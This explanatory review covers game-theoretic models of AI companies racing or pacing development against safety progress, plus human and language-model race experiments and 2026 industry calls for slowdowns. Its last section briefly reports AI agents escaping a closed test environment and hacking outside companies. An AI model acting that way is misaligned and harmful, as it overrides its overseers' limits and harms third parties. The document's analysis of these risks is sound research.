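Let news take two units of time on average, with the other numbers as before. If a firm stops and its rival turns out to be irrational, the firm's future is worth 0.74 times its current profit, compared with 1.18 if it had kept racing, so a wasted stop costs it 0.44. There are two ways in which stopping might be worth that risk:

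- Rational firms may expect each other to stop at the same time. A firm that stops then gets 10 if its rival is rational. If it waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped, it gets only 5.45, because of the danger in the meantime. Stopping is better if 4.55·p is at least 0.44·(1 − p), that is, if p is at least 9%.
- A firm may stop first and hope that its rival will follow when it hears the news. This is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational, which is 2.07 more than racing, so p has to be at least 17%.

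These two limits divide trust into three zones. At low trust (below 9%), every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At medium trust (9% to 17%), rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. At high trust (above 17%), there is no equilibrium in which rational firms are certain to race forever. The chance that two rational firms do so is at most the square of a ratio, which is the odds p/(1 − p) at the 17% limit divided by the actual odds. If p is 50%, that chance is at most about 4%.

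High trust in this sense does not make the race safe, because a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. If each of the two firms has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one is irrational. At the 17% limit, the chance that both are rational is only 3%. The zones show when a rational firm would risk stopping. Here it would do so even when the other firm is unlikely to be rational, because the reward for stopping together is so large.

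Faster news affects the two limits in opposite ways:

| Average delay of news | Low trust below | High trust above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 13% |

When news travels faster, a firm that stops first learns sooner how the other responds, so it needs less trust in the other firm. But waiting for confirmation also becomes less dangerous, so each firm is more tempted to let the other stop first. If each firm thinks the other has an 8.3% chance of being rational, both stopping at once is an equilibrium when news takes 2.5 units of time. When the delay is shortened to 2, racing is the only equilibrium left. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

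Tan also expects monitoring to reduce the risk in some cases and increase it in others, but for a different reason. If a state can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for years, it can take its time. Near the end of the race, however, a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

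Tan makes a catastrophe worse by increasing its cost, whereas Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability. This difference does not explain why the models disagree, because a higher cost would also restrain Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Suppose a disaster cost each firm its future profits plus an equal further loss. A firm whose rival stood still would then stop when g was twice the hazard. In the contest with λ₀ = 0.2, the upper bound would fall from 3.5 to 1.7.

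The disagreement comes from what a player expects to happen if it holds back. In Tan's formulas, the follower is a state whose rival has deployed, and there is no payoff for the case in which neither deploys. If that payoff is zero, the example with V = 4 and D = 20 becomes a game of trust. A state that deploys alone expects −1.8, so it would rather wait if its rival also waits. But if its rival deploys, it would rather deploy too, because waiting gives it −4, while each state expects −2.9 if both try to deploy and a coin toss decides which of them leads. Deploying is then the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to deploy. That threshold rises to 84% if D is 40 and to 97% if D is 200. The cost of the disaster therefore matters to a state unless it is certain its rival will deploy.

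Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike survives if its rival refrains too, so Tan sets the payoff from waiting at about zero. The value at which a first strike becomes attractive is then

V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

This is the break-even value from before, and it rises with D.

The cancellation also occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model if the rival will certainly never stop. Per unit of current profit, a firm then gets 1/(r + λ − α + b) by racing and 1/(r + λ + b) by stopping. Racing is better however high the hazard is, because stopping does not reduce it.

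Even a rival that answers restraint with restraint may not be enough if the danger outlasts the race. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard continue at its highest level after both firms have stopped. A firm cannot remove the danger that already exists, so it considers only how much further progress would add. The upper bound is then where

g = λ′ / (r + λ)

and λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with the level of technology. In the contest example, the right side never reaches 0.4, while g is 0.8 for two firms that are even. The upper bound disappears. A technology that remains dangerous after development has stopped, such as an AI system that is already running, may therefore give rivals much less reason to stop.

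Gan's model lies between the two extremes. A lab that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer even if its rivals do not respond, but with N labs it bears only 1/N of the harm it prevents. It accepts a further month of delay only if that would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + (N − 1)·κ·w

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and w is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. For Gan's three labs this is about 33 times the reduction that would be enough under a common rule. The catastrophe restrains the labs, but only if a month of delay makes a very large difference to safety. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added, so in theory they would slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, as Gan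 notes, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

In the 2022 model of Stafford and colleagues, too, the effect of a worse disaster depends on the rival. Enmity is measured relative to how bad the disaster is, so it halves if the disaster becomes twice as bad. Two equal players with an enmity of 0.3 could then both wait, which they could not do in the earlier example. But a leader may still deploy first if the laggard is going to deploy regardless.

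Tan defends the assumption of an unstoppable rival by distinguishing the time before a race from the race itself. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose whether to accelerate, while Tan's model starts after they have done so, when "the opponent's acceleration is the default". That claim about how rivals behave does not follow from the payoffs. *Racing to Ruin* quotes two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that suggest otherwise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's firms, and they lack a way to be sure of each other.

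### What growing safety knowledge would change

In Tan's model the technology becomes safer with time, but a state decides whether to race by comparing leading with following at a single moment, without considering how much safer deployment would be a year later. Tan lets V vary randomly, as Weeds did with the value of a patent, but leaves the option value of waiting to later research.

If it did, the disaster could matter even against a rival that was certain to deploy. Suppose the rival will deploy in a year, when the chance of a safe deployment will have risen from π to π′. A state that waits exposes itself to the rival's disaster, but to a less likely one. If the follower gets nothing, deploying now is better only if

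π·V − I > (π′ − π)·D

With V = 4 and I = 1 as before, and a chance of safety that rises from 80% to 85%, the left side is 2.2 and the right side is 0.05·D, so the state should let its rival go first if D is above 44. If the rival were going to deploy tomorrow, almost nothing would be learned before then, and only a very large D would justify waiting. The cancellation is therefore a good approximation when each state expects the other to move immediately, but not when safety would improve substantially before the rival could deploy.

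*Racing to Ruin* leaves out safety research. The hazard at each level of technology is fixed and known from the start, so a firm learns nothing by stopping, and a firm that stops cannot resume. If firms could resume, they would give up less by stopping, but each would also have to worry that the other might resume first. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem to future work.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows over time, and that growth is the only reason to slow down. A slower lab spends more months with each generation of dangerous systems. If it learned nothing about safety in that time, delay would only add to the danger, and in Gan's calibration labs would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. If safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the labs' original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But racing labs respond by raising the share of their computing power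 that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing includes both a safety threshold that rises over time and pauses that a firm can end whenever it likes. A higher hazard favours restraint in this model too, because each firm can see the other's capability and respond to it.

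## Keeping capability in step with growing safety knowledge

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety knowledge grows at a constant speed g, which is below 1 and which neither firm can influence. This knowledge determines the safety threshold, the highest capability that anyone can run without risking a disaster. A firm at speed 1 is racing, a firm at speed 0 is pausing, and two firms that move along the threshold at speed g are pacing. Employees of AI companies also use the word "pacing" in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support the tools that deliberate pacing would need.

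Only the capability frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, matters for safety. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above it, both firms face a hazard that is either constant or rises with the distance from the threshold. Unlike the permanent stops in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause doesn't end this danger at once. If safety knowledge raises the threshold at a rate g of 0.5 and the frontier is 0.1 above it when the pause begins, the danger lasts another 0.2 units of time.

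At any moment, firm 1 earns a profit of

exp(a·A₁ − b·A₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities and a is larger than b. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. If both advance equally, both earn more. Development itself costs nothing. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and this is the only harm from it that they take into account.

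### What pacing and racing are worth

If a firm discounts the future at rate r, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) to it. If a disaster can end the stream at a constant hazard rate λ, the value falls to 1/(r + λ − x).

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, their capabilities grow at speed g, so their profits grow at g(a − b) and there is no danger:

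Pacing = 1 / (r − g(a − b))

If both race, their profits grow at a − b, but the frontier is above the threshold from the first moment on and the distance keeps widening. With a constant hazard,

Racing = 1 / (r − (a − b) + λ)

Fudenberg and Koh assume that r is larger than a − b, because otherwise the profits of two firms racing without danger would have infinite value.

With a = 2, b = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Racing also has a 59% chance of leading to a disaster within one unit of time, and is certain to lead to one eventually.

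Most of the results allow the hazard to rise with distance. To compare such hazards, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same. With the numbers above, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 6.4 per unit of distance has an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm that discounts heavily gives little weight to the high hazards late in a race, so its effective hazard is lower than a patient firm's in the same race.

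### How racing and pacing can both be equilibria

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. They compare always racing with a strategy they call the pacing profile. Under the pacing profile, firms with equal capabilities race if they are below the threshold, pace once they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the frontier. The leader chooses its best speed given that the follower is racing.

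Theorem 1 sorts the possible cases by the effective hazard λ:

- If λ < (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov-perfect equilibrium has level firms pace forever from the threshold.
- If (1 − g)(a − b) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two cutoffs come from what a firm gains by racing instead of pacing. A racing firm advances faster by 1 − g. Its profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)a if its rival does not respond, but by only (1 − g)(a − b) if the rival matches it. Between the cutoffs, racing would be worth the danger only if the rival did not respond.

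In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | Pacing |

A firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold can always secure the racing value by racing, because the rival cannot go faster and so can neither overtake it nor add to the danger. At a hazard of 0.4, both firms value racing more than pacing, so either would abandon a plan to pace, and better coordination would not help. The rest of society might prefer pacing, since it would also suffer from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore some of that harm. In the example, racing at a hazard of 0.4 would be worth less than pacing if a disaster also cost each firm a fine of slightly more than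 a tenth of one time unit's profit.

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down. If a firm is level with a rival that always races, slowing down only makes it fall behind. It does not reduce the danger, because the rival's capability then determines the frontier.

A leader can reduce the danger for a while by pacing, but a racing follower can then catch up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while the follower races, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profit stays constant, because its own progress adds as much as the follower's takes away, and this period is worth 0.150 to the leader. If the follower keeps racing after that, the leader races too, and the rest of the race is worth 0.345, or 0.189 after discounting. Pacing first is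 therefore worth 0.340 in total, against 0.345 for racing from the start.

If the follower would pace once it had caught up, the later period would be worth 0.400, or 0.220 after discounting, and the slowdown would be worth 0.370, so the leader should slow down. The follower behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so the leader can't learn anything about its intentions by watching it race.

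When the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by pacing even if its rival will never slow down. As long as it stays ahead, pacing alone is worth 1/(r + b − ga) = 0.333 to the leader, and racing is worth less. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The theorem rules out only this strategy, and there may still be other equilibria in which firms sometimes run ahead of safety.

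The pacing profile does not always lead to pacing. Shared restraint begins only after the follower has caught up, so a leader that is far ahead has to wait a long time to benefit from it. At a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a leader at the threshold slows down only if its lead is at most 0.29. With a larger lead, it races forever. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead allows more caution. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, and any lead that the leader gives up reduces its profit.

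Firms that are level with each other also keep racing if they are already too far above the threshold. At the same hazard, they pause only if they are at most 0.06 above the threshold. At that limit, safety knowledge takes 0.12 units of time to catch up, and the chance of a disaster in the meantime is 11%. If they are any further above the threshold, the firms expect to lose more by pausing than by continuing to grow. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, a leader may also race slightly past the threshold before pausing, because the hazard there is still small.

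### Faster safety progress, greater danger and patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because a firm gives up less growth by staying at the threshold. If the hazard is constant, meaning any step beyond the threshold is equally dangerous, both cutoffs shrink in proportion to 1 − g, so fast enough safety research removes the racing equilibrium. In the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 at g = 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.1 at g = 0.95. At a hazard of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55.

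A value of g close to 1 may not be enough to prevent racing if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. Suppose the hazard is κ times that distance. Racing firms move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, so when g is close to 1 they stay near it for a long time. The gain from racing and the danger are then both small, and they shrink in the same proportion as g approaches 1.

Suppose g is close to 1. Two racing firms effectively discount later profits at r − (a − b), which is 2 in the example, so on average they look about half a unit of time ahead. By then the hazard has reached roughly κ(1 − g)/2. If we set this equal to the two cutoffs, (1 − g) × 1 and (1 − g) × 2, the factor 1 − g cancels, giving κ = 2 and κ = 4. Between these values, racing and pacing are both equilibria however close g comes to 1.

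| Speed of safety progress | Pacing is an equilibrium if κ is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| g close to 1 | 2 | 4 |

With κ = 3, both equilibria exist in either row. Faster safety progress still delays the danger, as the chance of a disaster reaches 50% after about one unit of time if g is 0.5 and after about three if g is 0.95. But the firms hardly care about anything so distant. At a discount rate of r = 3, they value a profit three units away at about a ten-thousandth of a profit today. Patience has more effect. If r falls to 2, the two limits fall to 1 and 2, and a hazard with κ = 3 then rules out racing when g is close to 1. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't change the cutoffs, because the race is no more dangerous later than at the start.

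A higher hazard also favours pacing, so it matters which kind of safety research speeds up. Research that raises g allows firms to run more capable systems without danger. Other research might make it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold. At a constant hazard of 1.1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If such research lowered the hazard to 0.4, both firms would prefer to race, and the risk within one unit of time could rise from zero to 33%. The 2022 model has the same kind of risk compensation, but here the firms would respond by speeding up.

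### Threats to resume the race

When Fudenberg and Koh allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play, a simple agreement can support pacing. Both firms pace as long as neither has ever raced, and both race forever once either does. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, the threat to race is credible, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races, whatever the firms' positions. Under that condition, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing at every level of capability they will pass through.

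This result also covers firms with different and much more general profit functions, as long as a firm's own progress always raises its profit at a rate of at least a and its rival's progress never raises it. The condition has to hold for both firms, so they cannot reach an agreement if either would do better in a race. It also has to hold in the future. If the firms can foresee a level of capability at which racing will become more profitable for one of them, they cannot sustain permanent pacing today.

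With the original profit function, the condition is the same as the lower cutoff in Theorem 1, so the threat does not make pacing possible in any new cases. In the 2022 model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a similar threat allowed more hostile players to wait. The results differ because a firm that breaks away from pacing is visibly ahead in the current state, and its rival already responds to that lead under the Markov strategy. In the 2022 model, a player that deploys and fails harmlessly may leave both knowledge levels unchanged, and in that case only a strategy that depends on the past can punish it.

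Firms that can respond to each other's past behaviour can also sustain arrangements that are more profitable than pacing but less safe. In one example, two firms care a great deal about being ahead. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 100% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 95%. Both firms discount at 10% a year, the hazard above the threshold is 10% a year, and g is 0.5. Per dollar of current yearly profit, pacing is worth about $13 to each firm and joint racing about $7. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms in this position can do better by taking long turns, with one racing while the other waits, under the threat of permanent racing if either breaks the arrangement. Each firm would then get more than $20, because its profits grow fast enough during its turn to outweigh both the discounting and the danger. The first turn takes the frontier above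 the threshold, so firms that cooperate to maximise their profits may expose everyone to a danger that the firms could have avoided.

The other results for subgame-perfect equilibria hold for narrower ranges of the parameters. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ is greater than (a² + b²)/(a − b), then perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level at the threshold. The second condition, which limits how much the firms can gain by letting one of them build a large lead, is demanding. In the running example with a hazard of 0.4, r + λ is 3.4 and would have to exceed 5, so the theorem does not exclude other outcomes.

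If r is greater than a and g is greater than 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date in all of these equilibria. The limit depends on the payoff a firm can guarantee itself. A firm can always race, or it can pause for a time and let its rival run ahead and set the frontier. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has a reason to let safety catch up, which protects the paused firm. The paused firm may therefore be able to guarantee itself more than the value of racing. If so, pausing earlier becomes more attractive, and repeating the argument raises the guarantee further. An outcome that was too dangerous would give the firms less than this guarantee, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The limit is below the risk of an all-out race only if the guarantee is worth more than racing.

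### Capability that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In practice, a company's best model may be in its laboratory for some time before outsiders know about it. In the last part of the paper, each firm deploys every advance after a fixed lag L. Until then, the advance earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and to race if they see a departure. A firm that secretly starts to race has L units of time before the rival notices. It then has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because neither can go faster than the other when both race. The value of this breach, counted from the time when its first results are deployed, lies between two extremes. If the rival responded at once, it would be the racing value of 0.345. If the rival never responded, it would be

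1 / (r − a + gb + λ)

which is 1/2.4 = 0.417 at a constant hazard of 0.9. For a lag of L, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives

Value of a secret race = 0.417 − 0.072 · exp(−2.4L)

Pacing is worth 0.400. The breach becomes worthwhile when exp(−2.4L) falls below 0.232, which happens at L = 0.61. A lag of that length gives the firm a lead of 0.30 and profits 36% higher than it would earn in a level race. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

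| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out, so secrecy does not undermine pacing. Below 0.5, the firms prefer racing and openness does not help. Transparency matters between these values, especially near 0.5, where pacing fails if a rival takes even a short time to find out that a firm is racing.

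The limit of 0.61 is a poor guide to how many months real companies could keep a model secret without making pacing impossible. If the discount rate of 3 represents 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years and the longest lag is 18 years. But the limit shrinks when profits depend heavily on being ahead. For the two firms in the yearly example, it is about 1.6 years at a hazard of 10% a year and less than five months at 4%. At the 4% hazard, a company that keeps a new model to itself for half a year could make pacing impossible.

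Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. Larsen and Dean (2026) likewise begin their proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* with audited disclosure of how companies use their computing power. Here a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain, whereas faster news sometimes made restraint harder in *Racing to Ruin*. The difference is that the firms here are already pacing and each knows the other is rational, so neither is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

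Openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. At every lag and every hazard, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own plan. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down, even if the rival can see it slow.

The assumption that hidden capability is harmless fits a product awaiting release better than an AI system already in use inside the company. Such a system might cause a disaster before anyone outside knew about it. If it also sped up the company's research, a firm that broke the agreement could build a larger lead during the same lag.

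### Safety knowledge in common and in private hands

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a player's own knowledge governs both its capability and its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm controls its own capability, but both firms have the same safety knowledge.

Two players who wait in the 2022 model are still competing to reach level 3, whereas two firms that pace gain no advantage over each other and can stay even indefinitely. The firms do give up growth, so their willingness to hold back depends on how fast safety improves. In the 2022 model, that speed affects players' willingness to wait only if waiting itself lowers their payoffs.

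A successful deployment in the 2022 model also leaves the rival no chance to respond, whereas a firm that breaks away from pacing builds up its advantage gradually, and its rival can speed up as soon as it notices. The threat of this response helps sustain pacing. When capability is hidden, pacing requires a hazard closer and closer to (1 − g)a as the lag grows. At that level, a firm would hold back without any fear of retaliation. A technology that let the leader disable its rivals would have a similar effect, since they could no longer retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful results therefore apply better to companies that compete for profits over many years than to states that expect the first success to decide everything.

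Because safety knowledge is shared, a follower under the pacing profile can also race to catch up without adding any danger, since the threshold that keeps the leader safe keeps the follower safe too. Real followers may be somewhere between these followers and the reckless laggards of the 2022 model. A company that copied a leader's capability but not its safety methods would have a lower threshold, and it could cause a disaster while still behind the frontier. Letting followers race would then be safe only if leaders published their safety methods promptly and followers used them.

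In Stafford and Trager's companion model, a leader can offer knowledge in return for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms already have all the safety knowledge, so a firm with a lead has to give up some of that lead instead.

Neither firm can speed up safety research, either. Suppose that pacing freed people and computing power for safety work, so that the threshold rose at a rate of 0.7 while the firms paced and 0.5 while they raced. In the running example, pacing would be worth 0.435 instead of 0.400, and level firms at the threshold would prefer it to racing at any constant hazard above 0.3, instead of 0.5. But if researchers needed the most advanced models to make progress, slowing the frontier might also slow safety research. If the threshold rose at only 0.3 while the firms paced, pacing would be worth 0.370, and they would prefer it only at hazards above 0.7.

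## Evidence from experiments, science and AI companies

In the models, restraint depends on how players respond to each other, how much safer waiting makes the technology, and how soon a rival notices that a player has stopped holding back. Few researchers have tested these assumptions. Experiments with people and with language models show how players respond in an artificial race, and a study of biologists shows how competition affects work that improves with time. The evidence about AI is mostly what companies said and did in 2026.

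### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online as rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

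Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. At the end, though, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those with a greater taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality and other traits, the difference between the 10% group and the others was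 no longer statistically significant.

The incentives may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, and the chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum. That player expects about 109 units if the maximum is 10%, and 99 if it is 90%. Taking slightly more risk than a careful rival is therefore tempting in every group, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If both players keep trying to take slightly more risk than the other until they always choose Unsafe, each expects 61 units at a maximum of 10%, but only 7 at 90%.

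The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If a player who is about level with the rival and has just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival, the estimated chance after an Unsafe move is about 65%. In a second analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

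The paper's evidence that falling behind makes some players reckless, as the 2022 model predicts, is weaker than its title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, an effect that was barely significant. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind was estimated to lower the chance of choosing it again. Position had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that ignores how its effect depends on the previous moves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The rules also gave laggards a reason to take risks that real laggards would not have, because a player who was sure to lose the race lost nothing by choosing Unsafe.

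### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had language models play the same game, each against another copy of itself. The next table compares five of the models with people and with a simulated population in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn most.

| How often players chose Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
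|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The simulated population almost completely abandons Unsafe between 60% and 90%, but people did not change their behaviour at all between these levels. This is a reason to distrust the sudden switches in models such as Stafford and colleagues'. A large group of people would probably change their behaviour more gradually, if they noticed the difference.

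Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the more cautious models. Over the first five rounds, Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. But Opus 5 came closest to switching suddenly from Unsafe as the risk rose, choosing it almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three and all of Opus 5's into two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, but it had little effect on GPT-5.4 nano, the model whose average was closest to the human one. A model can thus match the human average without responding to a rival as people do, so simulations with language models are a poor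 substitute for experiments with people.

A short description of the company's executive had more effect on most models than anything that happened in the race. In the five models given such descriptions, changing the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). With an executive fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%). Part of this reversal may occur because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be ahead.

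It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Neither experiment tests the central idea of the models in which knowledge grows. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and nobody learned how to make an Unsafe round less dangerous. Players also could not really wait, because even choosing Safe moved them towards the finish. To test the choice between deploying and waiting, an experiment would need a risk that falls while players hold back and an accident that costs both players their earnings.

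### Scientists who rush to publish

In structural biology, waiting improves the result. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. A team can publish early, or refine its structure and risk another team publishing first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive to measure how competition affects this choice.

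They counted two projects as a race if different teams were working on identical proteins at the same time. They measured how attractive a protein was by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using facts known before the work began, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. The archive also contains objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve.

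Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Proteins at the 90th percentile were four percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race. Teams finished their structures over two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins might also be harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their structures fell less as a protein's promise rose than it did for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have fallen as much. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers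 who were led to expect strong competition also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

This is the best evidence that fear of preemption shortens a wait even when professionals know that waiting would improve their work. It also supports the idea that a larger prize can make a race less safe by attracting more competitors. Competitors can rush even when the winner doesn't take everything. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that the losers of these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish. In the 2022 model, mutual waiting depends on how the danger of acting compares with the harm from losing, so even a small loss can cause haste if cutting corners barely harms the team that does it.

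This evidence applies less well to disasters that would harm everyone. A poor protein structure does not destroy the competing laboratory, and other scientists can replace the structure with a better one. Hill and Stein found that later work recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of about $120,000 for a typical new structure, or between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Later work could not undo a catastrophe, so we cannot tell from the biologists' haste whether they would have waited if rushing had endangered everyone.

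### Companies that say they would slow down

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic on 4 June became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement requesting tools to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day. SmarterX lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

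In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that would stop too, and a rival's signature on the letter might raise that estimate. But signing had almost no downside and obliged nobody to slow down, so a company that intended to race regardless could also have signed. In its statement of support, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

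By September some of the language was more urgent. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). These matching calls from two close competitors are some evidence against Tan's assumption that a rival will certainly deploy. The evidence would be stronger if either company had slowed down a great deal and the other had followed.

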